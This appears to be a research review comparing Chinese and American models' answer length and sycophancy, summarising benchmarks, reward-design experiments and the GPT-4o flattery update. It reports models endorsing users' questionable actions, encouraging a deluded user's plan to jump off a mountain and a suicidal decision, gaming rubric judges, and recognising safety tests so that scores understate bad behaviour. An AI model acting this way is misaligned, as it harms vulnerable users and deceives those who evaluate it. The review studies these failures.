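| GPQA Diamond | 87.6 (14) | 84.5 (13) | 82.4 (7) | 91.9 (8) |
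| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 31.5 (24) | 23.9 (29) | 25.1 (21) | 38.4 (13) |

K2 Thinking used an average of about 29,000 tokens across the seven tests, compared with about 24,000 for K2.5, 18,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14,000 for Gemini. K2.5 beat DeepSeek on every test, but Gemini beat K2.5 on six of the seven with about 40% fewer tokens. Although more thinking usually helps a given model, the amount of thinking is a poor predictor of which model will do better.

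The token counts include both the trace and the final answer. Most of the tokens must belong to the trace, at least in the mathematics tests, where the answer is typically a number or an expression with a short solution. Differences in token counts between companies also only approximate differences in text length, because each company's models divide words into tokens differently.

K2.5 used 16% fewer tokens than K2 Thinking, a smaller drop than the 25–30% that Moonshot measured for Toggle. K2.5 also had more pretraining and different fine-tuning data, so the two figures needn't match. On GPQA, K2.5 used slightly more tokens than K2 Thinking.

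GRPO's length bias probably affects output length less than differences in training problems, example traces and length penalties do. K2.5's objective doesn't favor long wrong answers, yet in these results K2.5 wrote about a third more than DeepSeek-V3.2, which comes from the company that developed GRPO.

Moonshot didn't include a Qwen model. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model used about 1,000 tokens on factual questions. That figure can't be compared with those for competition mathematics, because the number of tokens depends so much on the question.

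The companies have since replaced all three Chinese models in this comparison. DeepSeek says V4-Pro uses tokens more efficiently than V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, based on a chart of scores against cost at different effort levels. That could mean higher scores for the same number of tokens rather than shorter outputs.

### Did K2 learn to answer succinctly?

None of these token counts measures how long a model's replies are in ordinary conversation, but DeepSeek published such figures for R1 in January 2025. R1's final answers, without the trace, averaged 689 tokens on Arena-Hard and 2,218 characters (roughly 350–400 words of English) on AlpacaEval 2.0. DeepSeek called these answers concise and took them as a sign that R1 wasn't winning over the judge models through length alone. It is harder to tell whether the answers were concise for the requests, because an average doesn't separate necessary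 explanation from padding.

Moonshot gives no comparable figure for K2, so its report doesn't show whether the clarity rubric made answers shorter. There is reason to expect shorter answers, since the rubric favors succinct ones and the token budget discourages very long ones. But the engagement rubric can reward additional material, and the critic may have learned a preference for longer answers from its preference data.

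It's also unclear whether the later thinking models kept any habit of succinctness. K2 Thinking's long traces aren't evidence against it. K2.5 could have picked up a succinct style from the older models' answers during fine-tuning, but its judges score answers on an "appropriate level of detail", which is a weaker requirement than succinctness and could justify a long answer.

The weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could compare the lengths of the models' answers. They could give the same few hundred everyday requests to K2, to K2.5 in its instant and thinking modes, and to the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models of the time without thinking, and count only the words after any reasoning trace. If K2's answers were clearly shorter and just as complete, that would fit what the rubric rewards, but it wouldn't prove that the rubric was the cause.

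Thinking may make it harder for a model to write to a requested length. On Alibaba's internal length test, Qwen3-32B did much worse with thinking than without it, even though thinking slightly improved its score on IFEval.

### Rankings corrected for style

If voters like long or elaborately formatted answers, a model can climb a ranking without being more helpful. Chatbot Arena therefore also offers rankings with "style control". It extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for style:

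$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two models' scores, $d$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much that difference sways voters in general. The full version has several such terms, for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's answers are usually longer, and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that gap, only 0.11 remains. The corrected ranking would predict that A wins about 53% of votes when the answers have the same length. But the correction can remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they include a useful warning that B's leave out, the correction will count some of the warning's value as an effect of length.

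According to DeepSeek's account in *Nature*, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the style-controlled ranking on 24 January 2025. The ranking corrects for length and formatting, so these are unlikely to explain R1's position, but flattery could still have helped because the correction doesn't cover tone. Moonshot doesn't say whether the July 2025 ranking that placed K2 fifth was corrected for style. It also gives only one win rate per category for Arena-Hard, so it isn't clear how much of K2's large lead in creative writing would remain after a correction.

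For V4, DeepSeek had people score style and substance separately. Annotators compared V4-Pro in Think Max mode with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had written each response. V4-Pro won or tied in 63% of cases. Its main strengths were task completion and content quality, but its formatting still needed a lot of work.

Annotators observed that V4's final answers often included insights and checks that nobody had asked for, and used long, connected passages where Opus tended to use simple bullet points. They also found V4 less good at condensing long texts into short summaries. The extra material may well be welcome in a business report, but it could easily make answers in a quick chat too wordy.

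## Measured flattery and deference in Chinese and American models

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because researchers first have to decide what the model should have written. The best-known tests check whether a model approves of bad behavior, accepts a false claim or goes along with a delusion, so they measure deference more than flattery. Nearly all the results for named models come from versions released in 2024 and 2025.

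### Approval of users' conduct

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 models endorsed what users had done when the users asked for personal advice. Seven of the models were American, two were French, and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B). *Science* published the study on 26 March 2026, according to the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网, *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？*, 2026).

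The researchers used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist for comparison.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", all of which the community had judged to be the poster's fault.
- About 6,500 sentences from an advice forum that describe questionable actions, such as dodging a landlord or pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

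When the models had to give a one-word verdict on the Reddit disputes, they sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. This rose to 56% when they could answer freely.

For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the action, those that explicitly rejected it, those that endorsed it only by implication and those that were neutral. The endorsement rate counts only the explicit replies:

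$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit endorsements}}{\text{explicit endorsements} + \text{explicit rejections}}$$

The table gives this rate, in percent, for six of the models. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show the share of all replies from each model that endorsed or rejected a questionable action.

| Model | Advice: endorsement rate | Questionable actions: endorsement rate | Endorsed, share of all replies | Rejected, share of all replies |
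|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6 | 25.3 | 9.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 67.4 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.9 | 56.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3 | 70.7 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 21.6 | 4.4 | 15.8 |

On requests for advice, the 11 models endorsed users' actions 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often as people did (39%). Cheng and colleagues describe the gap as 47%, but they mean percentage points.

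DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of all 11 models on both sets, although Meta's Llama 4 Scout was within a point of it on both. Its replies could combine flattery with approval. One man wrote that he wanted to tell his former partner, five years after their breakup, that he still loved her and wanted to marry her. A human adviser replied that he was moving too fast and thinking only of himself. DeepSeek replied that it was "really moved by your story", then praised his personal growth and readiness to commit.

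GPT-5's rate of 56.6% on questionable actions is much less informative because it leaves out the 92% of replies in which the model took no explicit position. Across all replies, GPT-5 endorsed questionable actions as rarely as Qwen did, but it also objected to them least often of the six models. It may have been tactfully neutral, or it may have simply helped with whatever the user had in mind. DeepSeek-V3 does badly whether or not replies without an explicit position are counted.

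The researchers had reason to leave out the less explicit replies, because two human annotators agreed on only 49% of cases when using all four labels but on 84% when only separating endorsement from rejection. The annotators also judged 85% and 97% of a sample of the questionable actions harmful to affirm, so a few of the endorsements may have been reasonable.

The Qwen result comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that predates Qwen3 and its general stage of reinforcement learning, so it isn't good evidence about Alibaba's later models.

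A small experiment from July 2026 suggests that newer chatbots still favor the user. A reporter at the Chinese business news outlet Yicai gave several chatbots the same news article in separate conversations, once as the reporter's own work and once as the work of a hated colleague (第一财经, *顺着说、假装做，大模型“讨好型人格”成智能体时代新挑战*, 2026). DeepSeek, ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao all scored the article lower when they were told the colleague wrote it, DeepSeek by 2.3 points out of 10. That is a large gap, but part of it could be chance, because the experiment used one article and the report doesn't mention repeated runs.

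### What approval does to users

Cheng and colleagues also tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table compares those who received approval with those who didn't.

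| Measure | Reading a reply | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

These figures probably overstate the harm compared with a neutral adviser, because the live experiment compared advisers biased in opposite directions. The researchers told the approving version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Still, when the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the approving version did.

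In the reading experiment, tone mattered less than content. Some participants saw replies in the warm, casual style of a close friend, and others saw the same advice in plainer language. The warmer style didn't make people more convinced they were right or less willing to apologize. Training a model to drop friendly phrases, as Kimi K2's rule against opening compliments partly does, may therefore do little for users if the model still approves of everything they do.

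Participants also didn't seem to notice the bias. They described the approving version as objective or unbiased in 7% of their written comments and the disapproving version in 8%, a difference that could easily be chance. User ratings are a poor way to detect deference, because people can prefer a biased answer while believing it's fair.

### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests deference on questions with a provably correct answer, which personal disputes rarely have, by asking models to prove false mathematical statements. GPT-5-mini turned problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked and refined them. In one altered problem, models must prove that a certain polynomial has no nonreal roots, when the original problem was to prove that it has at least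 one.

The finished benchmark has 501 problems. A model fails if it accepts the false statement and invents a proof. It passes if it points out that the statement is false, recovers the original theorem, or does both. GPT-5-mini judged every response five times, and the majority verdict agreed with human labels in 95% of 240 cases.

In the table, "solved" means the model could solve the original, true version of a problem. The last two columns cover only the 318 problems that ask for a proof. All figures are percentages.

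| Model | False theorems accepted | Original problems solved | Accepted when it had solved the original | Accepted when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 64.7 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5 | 50.4 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 48.5 | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 39.6 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Grok 4 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
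| o4-mini | 46.3 | 44.1 | 37.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9 | 37.9 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Weak mathematical ability explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved about as many original problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro but accepted false theorems nearly twice as often. Even when it had solved the original problem, it tried to prove the false version 57% of the time. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters solved more problems than the one with 4 billion but also accepted more false theorems.

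DeepSeek and Qwen seem to fail on different kinds of problems. Qwen3-235B accepted 78.6% of the false statements that called for a proof, compared with 67.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The remaining 183 problems came from questions with a definite final answer, and asked the model to show that a wrong answer was right. Calculated from the totals, the acceptance rates on these were about 41% for Qwen, about 75% for DeepSeek and about 11% for GPT-5.

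Petrov and colleagues found that even Qwen3-4B could usually disprove a false statement when they asked it to, so its failures come largely from how the request is worded. They take this as evidence of sycophancy. But a model could also learn to take any theorem for granted, whoever presents it, because competition problems and textbooks nearly always ask for proofs of true statements. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by attributing the same theorem to the user in one prompt and to an anonymous worksheet in another.

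The benchmark includes no Kimi or Claude model. Its problems also date from 2025, so newer models may have seen the original versions in training. A later test, BrokenArXiv, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reduces this risk by taking its material from new research papers every month. The models can use software tools for calculations, so they have a chance to check a statement before trying to prove it. A response that claims to prove a false statement gets 0 points, and one that explicitly calls it false gets 3. The judge has separate categories for responses that quietly change the statement or acknowledge that the proof is unfinished.

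### Conversations with deluded users

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench tests how models respond to a user whose delusions may grow over a long conversation. The Decoder reports in *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* that the benchmark consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 plays the user, a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" who may chase a conspiracy theory or develop wild ideas.

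A separate judge model then reads the conversations. According to the project's documentation, *Spiral-Bench*, the judge checks for protective behavior, such as pushing back or calming the user down, and risky behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, giving harmful advice, sycophancy or claiming to be conscious. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86, where higher is safer, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. In September 2025, Ramendik reported that K2 was fifth overall but had the lowest sycophancy score of all, with only o3 close to it.

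*AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation* (2025) drew attention to K2's bluntness. Its author tested 11 models with nine fictional users, most of them caught up in a supposed scientific discovery or the belief that the world is a simulation. xAI's Grok-4 played each user, whose mental health got worse over 12 messages. Grok-4 also graded the replies on whether they confirmed delusions, pushed back or recommended professional help, and on nine criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn up from a manual for treating psychosis.

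DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and in one conversation it encouraged a user's plan to jump off a mountain to find out whether he could fly. GPT-4o pushed back about as much as V3 on average, but more towards the end, as the users' plans became more dangerous. DeepSeek's R1-0528 appeared somewhat more skeptical than V3, and GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o.

Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed one user's suicidal decision, but in another conversation it stopped cooperating when the user's plans became extreme. It told users they weren't crazy in almost 20% of its replies.

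K2 rejected delusions more firmly than any other model. It told one user, "What you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help." K2 scored high for pushing back, but the therapy manual advises against attacking a belief directly and recommends gentle curiosity and attention to how the belief affects the patient. The investigation therefore concludes that K2's manner is a poor way to talk to someone with psychosis.

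One commenter on the investigation rejected the manual as a standard, arguing that a general-purpose model should say outright when it thinks a person is wrong, and that training it to guide people tactfully towards its own view would teach it to manipulate them. The investigation's author replied that a model could learn to act like a therapist with deluded users and still give others candid feedback. Whether K2's bluntness is a strength or a weakness therefore depends on how one thinks a model should treat vulnerable users.

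Claude Sonnet 4 did well in the investigation but badly on Spiral-Bench. The author suspects that Claude responded to signs of distress, since the investigation's users had often lost a job or a partner, while those in Spiral-Bench were mostly curious and excited. Replacing Grok-4 with K2 as the simulated user in a quick trial made no apparent difference. If the author's explanation is right, a model can protect users who seem to be suffering and still encourage those who are happily losing touch with reality.

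### Whether K2 is as firm as it is blunt

These results suggest that K2 combines low flattery with low deference to deluded users. It had the lowest sycophancy score on Spiral-Bench and gave the firmest rejections in the investigation. But it ranked only fifth overall on Spiral-Bench, so it must have done less well on some of the other behaviors the benchmark measures.

There is much less evidence about how K2 responds to ordinary mistakes. Neither Petrov and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested a Kimi model. Noticing a subtle error in a theorem or a hidden loss in a business plan takes much more expert knowledge than doubting that someone can fly. K2 could therefore accept most false theorems, as DeepSeek and Qwen models do, even if it rejected every delusion.

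K2 resists flattery, but it can still mislead users. In the investigation, it often used phrases that implied it was a real person who had dealt with other people. A distressed user might give its firm advice more weight because the advice seemed to draw on this invented experience.

### Differences between models and between countries

No model leads every test. The table compares the best American result with the Chinese models' results. For the first three tests, a lower percentage is better.

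| Test | Best American result | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing users who ask for advice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78.5% | Qwen2.5-7B, 82.6%; DeepSeek-V3, 94.3% |
| Endorsing questionable actions | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 25.3% | Qwen2.5-7B, 21.6%; DeepSeek-V3, 70.7% |
| BrokenMath: accepting false theorems | GPT-5, 28.5% | Qwen3-4B, 55.5%; DeepSeek-V3.1, 70.1% |
| Spiral-Bench, overall safety | GPT-5 and o3, above 86 points | Kimi K2, fifth place; DeepSeek-R1-0528, 22.4 points |
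| Spiral-Bench, sycophancy only | o3, close to Kimi K2 | Kimi K2, lowest of all |
| Psychosis investigation | Claude Sonnet 4 did well | Kimi K2 gave the firmest rejections; DeepSeek-V3 did worst |

A model's country of origin is almost useless for predicting how readily it gives users the approval they want. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the seven American models and the two Chinese ones both had an average endorsement rate of 88% on requests for advice. On questionable actions, the American models averaged 52% and the Chinese ones 46%. That gap is far smaller than the differences within each country, since the American models ranged from 25% to 70% and the Chinese ones from 22% to 71%.

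Chinese models also differed widely in conversations with deluded users. K2 scored near the top of Spiral-Bench, while R1-0528 scored about a quarter as high as the leaders. Among American models, GPT-5 did well and Claude Sonnet 4 did badly.

BrokenMath is the exception. On average, the American models accepted 37% of its false theorems and the Chinese models 62%. The best Chinese model accepted 55.5%, more than the 46.3% accepted by the worst American model. The gap between the two countries' averages, about 24 points, is larger than the range among the American models (18 points) or the Chinese models (15 points).

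The difference between the models tested is real, but it is a weak basis for a claim about Chinese models in general. The four Chinese models come from only two developers, and two of them are very small. One of those two is a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so the four aren't independent of each other. The American models were mostly leading commercial ones, but they included GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download. It accepted 33.5% of the false theorems, which suggests that the gap isn't simply between open and closed models.

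### The Chinese academy's test

On 5 November 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released the results of a sycophancy test of 26 models. The technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体, *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布*) reports that the test focused on whether models stick to the facts, their own judgement and appropriate principles. The test is therefore closer to a test of deference than of flattery.

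The average sycophancy rate was 9.4%, and the highest was 25.5%. Fourteen models had rates above 10%, including six above 15%. Another 11 were below 5%, and only one was between 5% and 10%. So the average describes hardly any of the models, which seem to fall into two groups, one that rarely gives in and another that does so in at least one case in ten.

The announcement doesn't name the models, so nobody outside the academy can tell which group DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi models belong to, or whether the test included American ones. If most of the 26 models are Chinese, as seems likely, the results would be further evidence of large differences among Chinese models.

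It also gives no sample prompts or scoring rules. Without them, readers can't compare a rate of 9.4% with the 70% of false theorems that DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted. Most models would correct a user who says that Paris is in Italy, and a test full of such obvious mistakes would produce low rates even for models that accept most subtle ones.

### Judges, languages and settings

In nearly all of these tests, one language model grades another, and the grader's biases can affect the result. GPT-4o classified the replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues, including its own. In BrokenMath, GPT-5-mini wrote the false theorems and judged the responses, and GPT-5, the larger model in the same family, came first. Petrov and colleagues report that their results held up with other judges, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from the way GPT-5-mini wrote the problems. Spiral-Bench has a similar weakness,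 because K2 plays the user by default and so probably produced both sides of the conversation when it was the model being tested.

The language of the prompts may also matter. Cheng and colleagues took their disputes from English-language forums and acknowledge that the human replies probably reflect American norms. Readers in Chengdu and Chicago might disagree about who is at fault when a user refuses to lend money to a brother, and a model might reasonably answer differently in Chinese and English. A high endorsement rate in English is therefore weak evidence of how DeepSeek treats its Chinese users.

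Reasoning settings also differed. Petrov and colleagues gave every model its maximum reasoning budget, while Cheng and colleagues used default settings. In Cheng's study, GPT-5 could reason before answering but DeepSeek-V3 couldn't, so a comparison of the two also reflects the effect of reasoning. A fair test of DeepSeek-V4 and K3 would need separate results for each reasoning setting.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and got substantially different results on OpenAI's website than through the API. K2 again played the user, in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and two people and GPT-5 graded every reply. Results for the same model through the API also changed within two months, so a published score can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

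Instructions from the developer or user can also change the outcome. A reader of the psychosis investigation gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one of its examples along with the reader's own standing instructions, and the reply explained what was wrong with the user's beliefs. Many apps add their own instructions, which automated tests through an API usually leave out.

The larger problem is that the models are old. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have since released V4.1-Flash, K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, and the American companies have replaced most of their models too. The academy's test may well include some of these newer models, but without names readers can't tell whether DeepSeek has fixed the problems in V3 or whether K3 is still as blunt as K2.

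### Models that recognize a test

Scores for newer models may also be harder to trust, because some can tell when they are being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI and found that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Claude Opus 4.5 recognized tests almost 80% of the time.

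Neo Research used fictional scenarios, originally developed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Models may recognize ordinary sycophancy tests less often, because a request for relationship advice is less dramatic. But the simulated users in these tests can also be unconvincing. A commenter on the psychosis investigation pointed out that its simulated users wrote several sentences at a time with perfect spelling and grammar, while real people in such conversations often reply with just "yes" or "okay".

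If a model detects a test of sycophancy, it will probably correct the user more readily than it would in a real conversation, so the test will understate its sycophancy. This could distort comparisons between older and newer models. Suppose an older model endorses 70% of questionable actions and never detects a test. A newer model behaves just as badly in real conversations, but it detects half of the test prompts and endorses only 10% of the actions in those. It would endorse 40% on the test overall, and its developer could report a large improvement that users would not experience.

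Reasoning traces can partly show whether a model recognized a test. During Neo Research's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's trace included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. Researchers could compare the replies that follow such remarks with the rest, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in the trace. They could also use messages from real users, with their permission, and keep the one-word replies and spelling mistakes. Real messages would be more useful than traces for testing the original K2, which produces no separate trace.

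## Whether the reward designs explain the differences

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot reward different qualities in an answer, and their models differ in how much they flatter, how readily they defer and how much they write. The rewards may not be the cause, because the companies also used different pretraining data and example answers. But each reward design should affect some of these behaviors more than others, so we can check whether the models changed as expected.

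### Predictions and verdicts

K2's published rules penalize opening compliments but don't cover agreement with a user's mistake. If these rules had much effect, training should have reduced K2's compliments more than its deference to users' mistakes. K2's answers should also have become more confident, since Moonshot says its rubrics often penalize hedging. Alibaba used a preference score to make Qwen3 more engaging, so if people find praise engaging, Qwen3 should flatter users more after the general RL stage. Rule-based rewards don't depend on tone, so training on them should lengthen reasoning traces but barely change flattery.

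| Reward design | Expected change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| K2's rules on compliments and self-praise | Compliments fall more than deference | Untested |
| K2's rules on compliments and self-praise | Confidence rises | Untested, and K2 doesn't stand out among other models |
| Qwen3's preference score | Flattery rises after the general stage | Untested |
| Rule-based rewards | Reasoning traces get longer | Supported |
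| Rule-based rewards | Flattery changes little | Supported in two open models, though one agreed more with users' opinions |

Moonshot hasn't published scores for a version of K2 trained without the two rules. K2's low sycophancy score on Spiral-Bench fits the first prediction. But K2 was also unusually firm with deluded users, which a rule about compliments wouldn't cause by itself, so something else in its training probably contributed. K2 was overconfident in forecasting, but Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 were about as bad.

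Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B before and after the general stage but did not measure flattery. The model got better at noticing false premises during that stage, by 6.8 points in thinking mode. If the preference score encouraged deference, other parts of the training more than offset the effect on this test.

The prediction about longer traces has the best support. Outputs grew longer during training in both R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5, although GRPO's treatment of long wrong answers may have contributed to the growth in R1-Zero.

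*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether rule-based rewards affect flattery. It tested open models whose developers had released a version after every stage of training. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One test measured "social sycophancy", which includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's framing of a problem. As predicted, scores changed very little during the final stage. OLMo's fell from 87.9% to 86.8% and Tülu's rose from 73.7% to 74.0%.

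But OLMo's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the same stage. There is no obvious reason why checking mathematics answers would make a model favor a user's political views. Reinforcement learning may simply have made the model choose its most likely answer more consistently, which would strengthen an already strong tendency to agree.

### When only the reward changes

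Some experiments vary the reward and compare the resulting models with a baseline. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs in which the reward either emphasized or suppressed a particular value. After 1,000 steps, each model got a sycophancy score from 0 (it strongly challenges the user) to 6 (it explicitly validates the user). A neutral reward led to an average of 2.61. Of the 20 runs that emphasized a value, all except the mentorship run scored higher. All 20 runs that suppressed a value scored lower.

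Most individual effects were too small to be sure of, since 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the baseline's. The overall pattern is much harder to explain by chance, because the two groups differed from the baseline in opposite directions. An unusually high or low baseline would have made both groups appear to differ from it in the same direction.

Rewarding correct answers can also reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method designed for surveys, as a reward. The method treats several of the model's answers as if they came from different respondents, and scores both the answers and predictions of what the other respondents will say. Without the prediction part, the reward did not reduce sycophancy. The full reward worked about as well as GRPO with known correct answers.

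That fits the expectation that rule-based rewards discourage deference. But the paper covers only four experiments on one dataset, and it cautions that differences in how much the rewards varied could explain the results.

Developers can also penalize sycophancy directly. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the GRPO reward into several parts, including one for holding a position under pressure, one for following the evidence in the prompt and a penalty for hedging or flattery. A model can then be rewarded for changing its answer when the evidence changes, but not for giving in to an insistent user. But penalizing hedging and flattery as the same fault could cause the overconfidence that Moonshot warns about.

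Baldo and colleagues also saw a word spread in creative writing, as "Okay" had in their counseling experiment until a penalty covered it. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on short stories with a reward model based on human preferences. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8, while a second run with evolving penalties finished at 60.5.

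Repeated phrases also spread to the reasoning traces, which the reward model didn't score. So the preference reward may have affected R1's reasoning too, even though DeepSeek scored only the final answers for helpfulness.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Rubrics can change style in ways their designers didn't intend. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. They trained one version using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another using a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used three leading models to check the judges' decisions.

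With the weak judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The researchers also tried Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge, and it wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria. That is a reason for caution about systems such as K2 and V4, in which a model judges its own answers, though both are far larger than this Qwen model and their developers trained them to judge.

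Answers still got worse with the stronger judge. The three leading models judged the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but judged the original model's better on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the answer avoided a fault or whether a claim was true. K2's two prescriptive rules belong to this second, lightly weighted kind, because they penalize an answer for including things it should leave out.

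*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar failure in Qwen3-4B. ByteDance's Doubao-mini checked each answer against a list of medical criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met. Coverage of such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

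Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping that advice and adding a medical term.

Cutting the answers by 42% left the physicians' score about the same, so the extra length was mostly a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the loss. The harm also depended on the subject, since judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model in creative writing and dialogue.

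Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that conciseness declined in ordinary chat as well. They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The total rubric score kept rising, but the score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The researchers then compared answers on each broad quality separately, such as reliability or communication style, and gave every quality equal weight. This kept the answers more concise and raised the average Arena-Hard score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5.

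| Experiment | Model trained | Judge | Rubric | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | Conciseness down 2.91 points out of 7, overall quality down 1.02 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | Doubao-mini | Medical | Four times as long, physicians' criteria down from 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1 mini | Chat | Conciseness down, Arena-Hard down from a peak of 70.8 to an average of 67.4 |

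These experiments show that a judge with a list of criteria can make answers longer and worse. The three experiments are less independent than they look, because all of them used rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection, and trained small Qwen models. The table also doesn't measure compliments, so it is better evidence about verbosity than about flattery.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI has linked sycophancy in a released model to the rewards used to train it. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

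According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Changing the weight of one reward can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, and user ratings score the agreeable reply 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 40%, they give the agreeable reply a 0.2 advantage, and the candid reply still leads by 0.1. At 80%, that advantage grows to 0.4, and the agreeable reply leads by 0.1.

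This is valuable evidence because OpenAI could see the whole training process and had little reason to invent a fault in it. But the company changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and it has not published a version of the update with only the ratings removed. Its explanation is therefore a well-informed judgement, and the size of the ratings' effect remains unknown.

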